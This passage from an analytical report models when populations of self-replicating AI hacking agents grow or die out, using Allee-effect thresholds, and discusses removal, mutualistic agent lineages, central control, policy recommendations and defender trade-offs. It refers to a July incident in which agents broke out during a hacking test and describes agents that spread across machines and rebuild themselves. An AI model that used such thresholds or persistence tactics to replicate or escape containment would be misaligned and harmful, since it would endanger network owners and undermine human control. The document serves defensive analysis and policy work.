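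p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where β measures how much collaboration helps. The population grows only if it is larger than

N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20 per cent, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about one-fortieth, but the population can grow once it exceeds 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would therefore see the population shrink, although a population of 500 would grow. Ecologists call this kind of threshold, below which a population shrinks, a strong Allee effect. It is named after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

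The threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. The first four rows below come from Crawley and Tanaka, and the last two apply their formula to different losses.

| Version of the example | Population that grows |
|---|---|
| Original | Above 463 |
| Agents duplicate some of one another's work | Above 1,714 |
| A shared bottleneck limits the group's useful work | Above 550 |
| Large groups get in their own way | Between 761 and 2,610 |
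| Losses a quarter higher | Above about 2,900 |
| Losses a quarter lower | Above about 80 |

With a bottleneck, no population grows if β is below about 0.026. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. In the original version of the example, those values give thresholds from about 1,780 agents down to 88. Three group sizes are too few to determine which value of β is right. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than in any published cyber test.

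The model also assumes that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the size of the group, and that computing power never runs short. If each success instead added 50 agents regardless of the group's size, and a fifth of the group disappeared during each attempt, the group could never grow beyond 250. Takeoff thus depends on whether one break-in gives access to many machines or only a few.

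If there is a threshold, early removal has a large advantage. A population of 600 has to lose 23 per cent of its agents to fall below 463, while one of 6,000 has to lose 92 per cent. But defenders should aim well below the threshold. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, a population of 450 would lose less than 0.1 per cent of its agents per attempt, so a small chance increase could push it back above the threshold.

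Agents in this model never change, but selection among real agents could undo the gain. If the agents that survive removal are a quarter harder to remove, the threshold below which the population dies out falls from 463 to about 80, and a remnant of 100 would grow instead of dying out. Cutting the agents' communications at the same time would help, because agents working alone gain nothing from being numerous.

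Cadotte reaches a similar result for two lineages that help each other, for instance when one steals logins and the other finds computing power. With populations measured in thousands, his example starts with 1,000 agents of each kind. Either lineage alone would shrink to about 13 agents in 15 generations, but together they grow to about 127,600. Both shrink if they start with no more than 250 each. Testing or removing one kind at a time therefore shows little about what the two can do together.

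Dubber and Lazar are more pessimistic about removal. They expect a military agent to spread pieces of its model over many machines and repair itself after losses, so defenders could not be sure they had removed it until they had found every piece. They concede that running a model this way is slow and difficult. Their warning applies to agents that can rebuild from a few survivors, whereas Crawley and Tanaka's threshold applies to agents that cannot persist in small numbers. In either case, a hostile operator who kept a copy can relaunch the population.

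### Central control and the case against it

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose controlling the agents' reproduction. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that, before COVID-19, people already knew the routes by which new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly.

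The principle supports acting early, but it covers only cost-effective measures, and complete control would be very expensive, if possible at all. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats Boudry's view that the danger depends on the selection pressures. A regulator who accepted this view would focus more on what operators reward and less on counting copies. A central authority would also be an attractive target, because anyone who broke into it could approve their own agents.

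Imperfect control can still be useful. In the source-sink example, a fixed authorised population that leaks one stray per 100 agents has only about 20 strays at a time. But the limit works only if the people running the agents accept it, and a hostile operator would not.

### Seven recommendations and a manual fallback

The March 2026 report that introduced the term HACCA judges that a blanket ban is unlikely to succeed soon, because governments will want such agents for espionage and other purposes. It makes seven recommendations instead:

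| Recommendation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Track what agents can do and who has them | Nothing directly, but it shows when other measures are needed |
| Share information about incidents | How soon defenders find and remove agents |
| Fund research on defence | How many attacks succeed |
| Strengthen critical services, especially poorly funded ones | How many encounters end in a break-in |
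| Tighten access to models, computing and finance | Resources |
| Set legal and policy limits on use | Who may launch agents, and against what |
| Fund research on keeping one's own agents under control | How many authorised agents go astray |

The fourth measure may matter most in the short run. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 68 per cent, at an average of $152 per task. But a patch only protects a system once it is installed. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were exploiting, while attackers began exploiting newly disclosed flaws after five days on average. Hospitals, for example, cannot simply switch off medical systems to install updates. Faster discovery could even help attackers if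 installation stays slow.

Dubber and Lazar also call for defensive AI that detects unusual behaviour, and for fallbacks that do not depend on computers. Water and power stations would keep manual controls, and operators would keep paper records and ways to signal and recover offline. Agents cannot evolve a way to hack purely manual controls. But fallbacks, like the leaky vaccine given to chickens, reduce the damage from an infection without reducing its spread. Operators who have fallbacks may therefore tolerate infections that endanger neighbours who lack them.

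Network owners can set up network zones, varied passwords and manual controls without anyone's permission, and these work against any attacker, including one who uses an open-weight model. Suppliers can restrict computing power and accounts, but only for their own customers. Limits on copying and alteration would slow evolution most directly, but they affect only operators who obey them. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a treaty would help, because inspectors cannot verify secret attack methods without making them worthless, and leaked code spreads quickly, as the tools stolen from the US National Security Agency did.

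Limits on law-abiding operators are still worth having, because the July agents belonged to such an operator. Crawley and Tanaka propose that laboratories enlarge their groups of agents gradually and measure at each size how well the agents could increase their own numbers. This test is itself dangerous, since the July break-in began during a test of hacking skills. The laboratory would need an isolated network that holds even when a thousand agents work together to find a way out.

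### What defenders give up

A company that limits its agents may give an advantage to attackers who don't limit theirs. If the company takes two weeks to approve each change and attackers change their agents daily, the attackers get 14 revisions for every one of the company's. A cap on the number of agents leaves the company short of them during a large attack. Deleting the agents' notes after each task discards what they learned, and keeping agents apart prevents them from sharing discoveries about flaws in the company's software.

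The company can avoid some of these losses. Staff could review the agents' notes and add the useful ones to the next master copy, which would keep much of what the agents learned without letting them write directly to their successors. The company could also approve in advance a reserve of extra agents that would run for a fixed time and then stop. A defending agent does not need to open cloud accounts or start copies outside its owner's network, so the company loses almost nothing by forbidding both.
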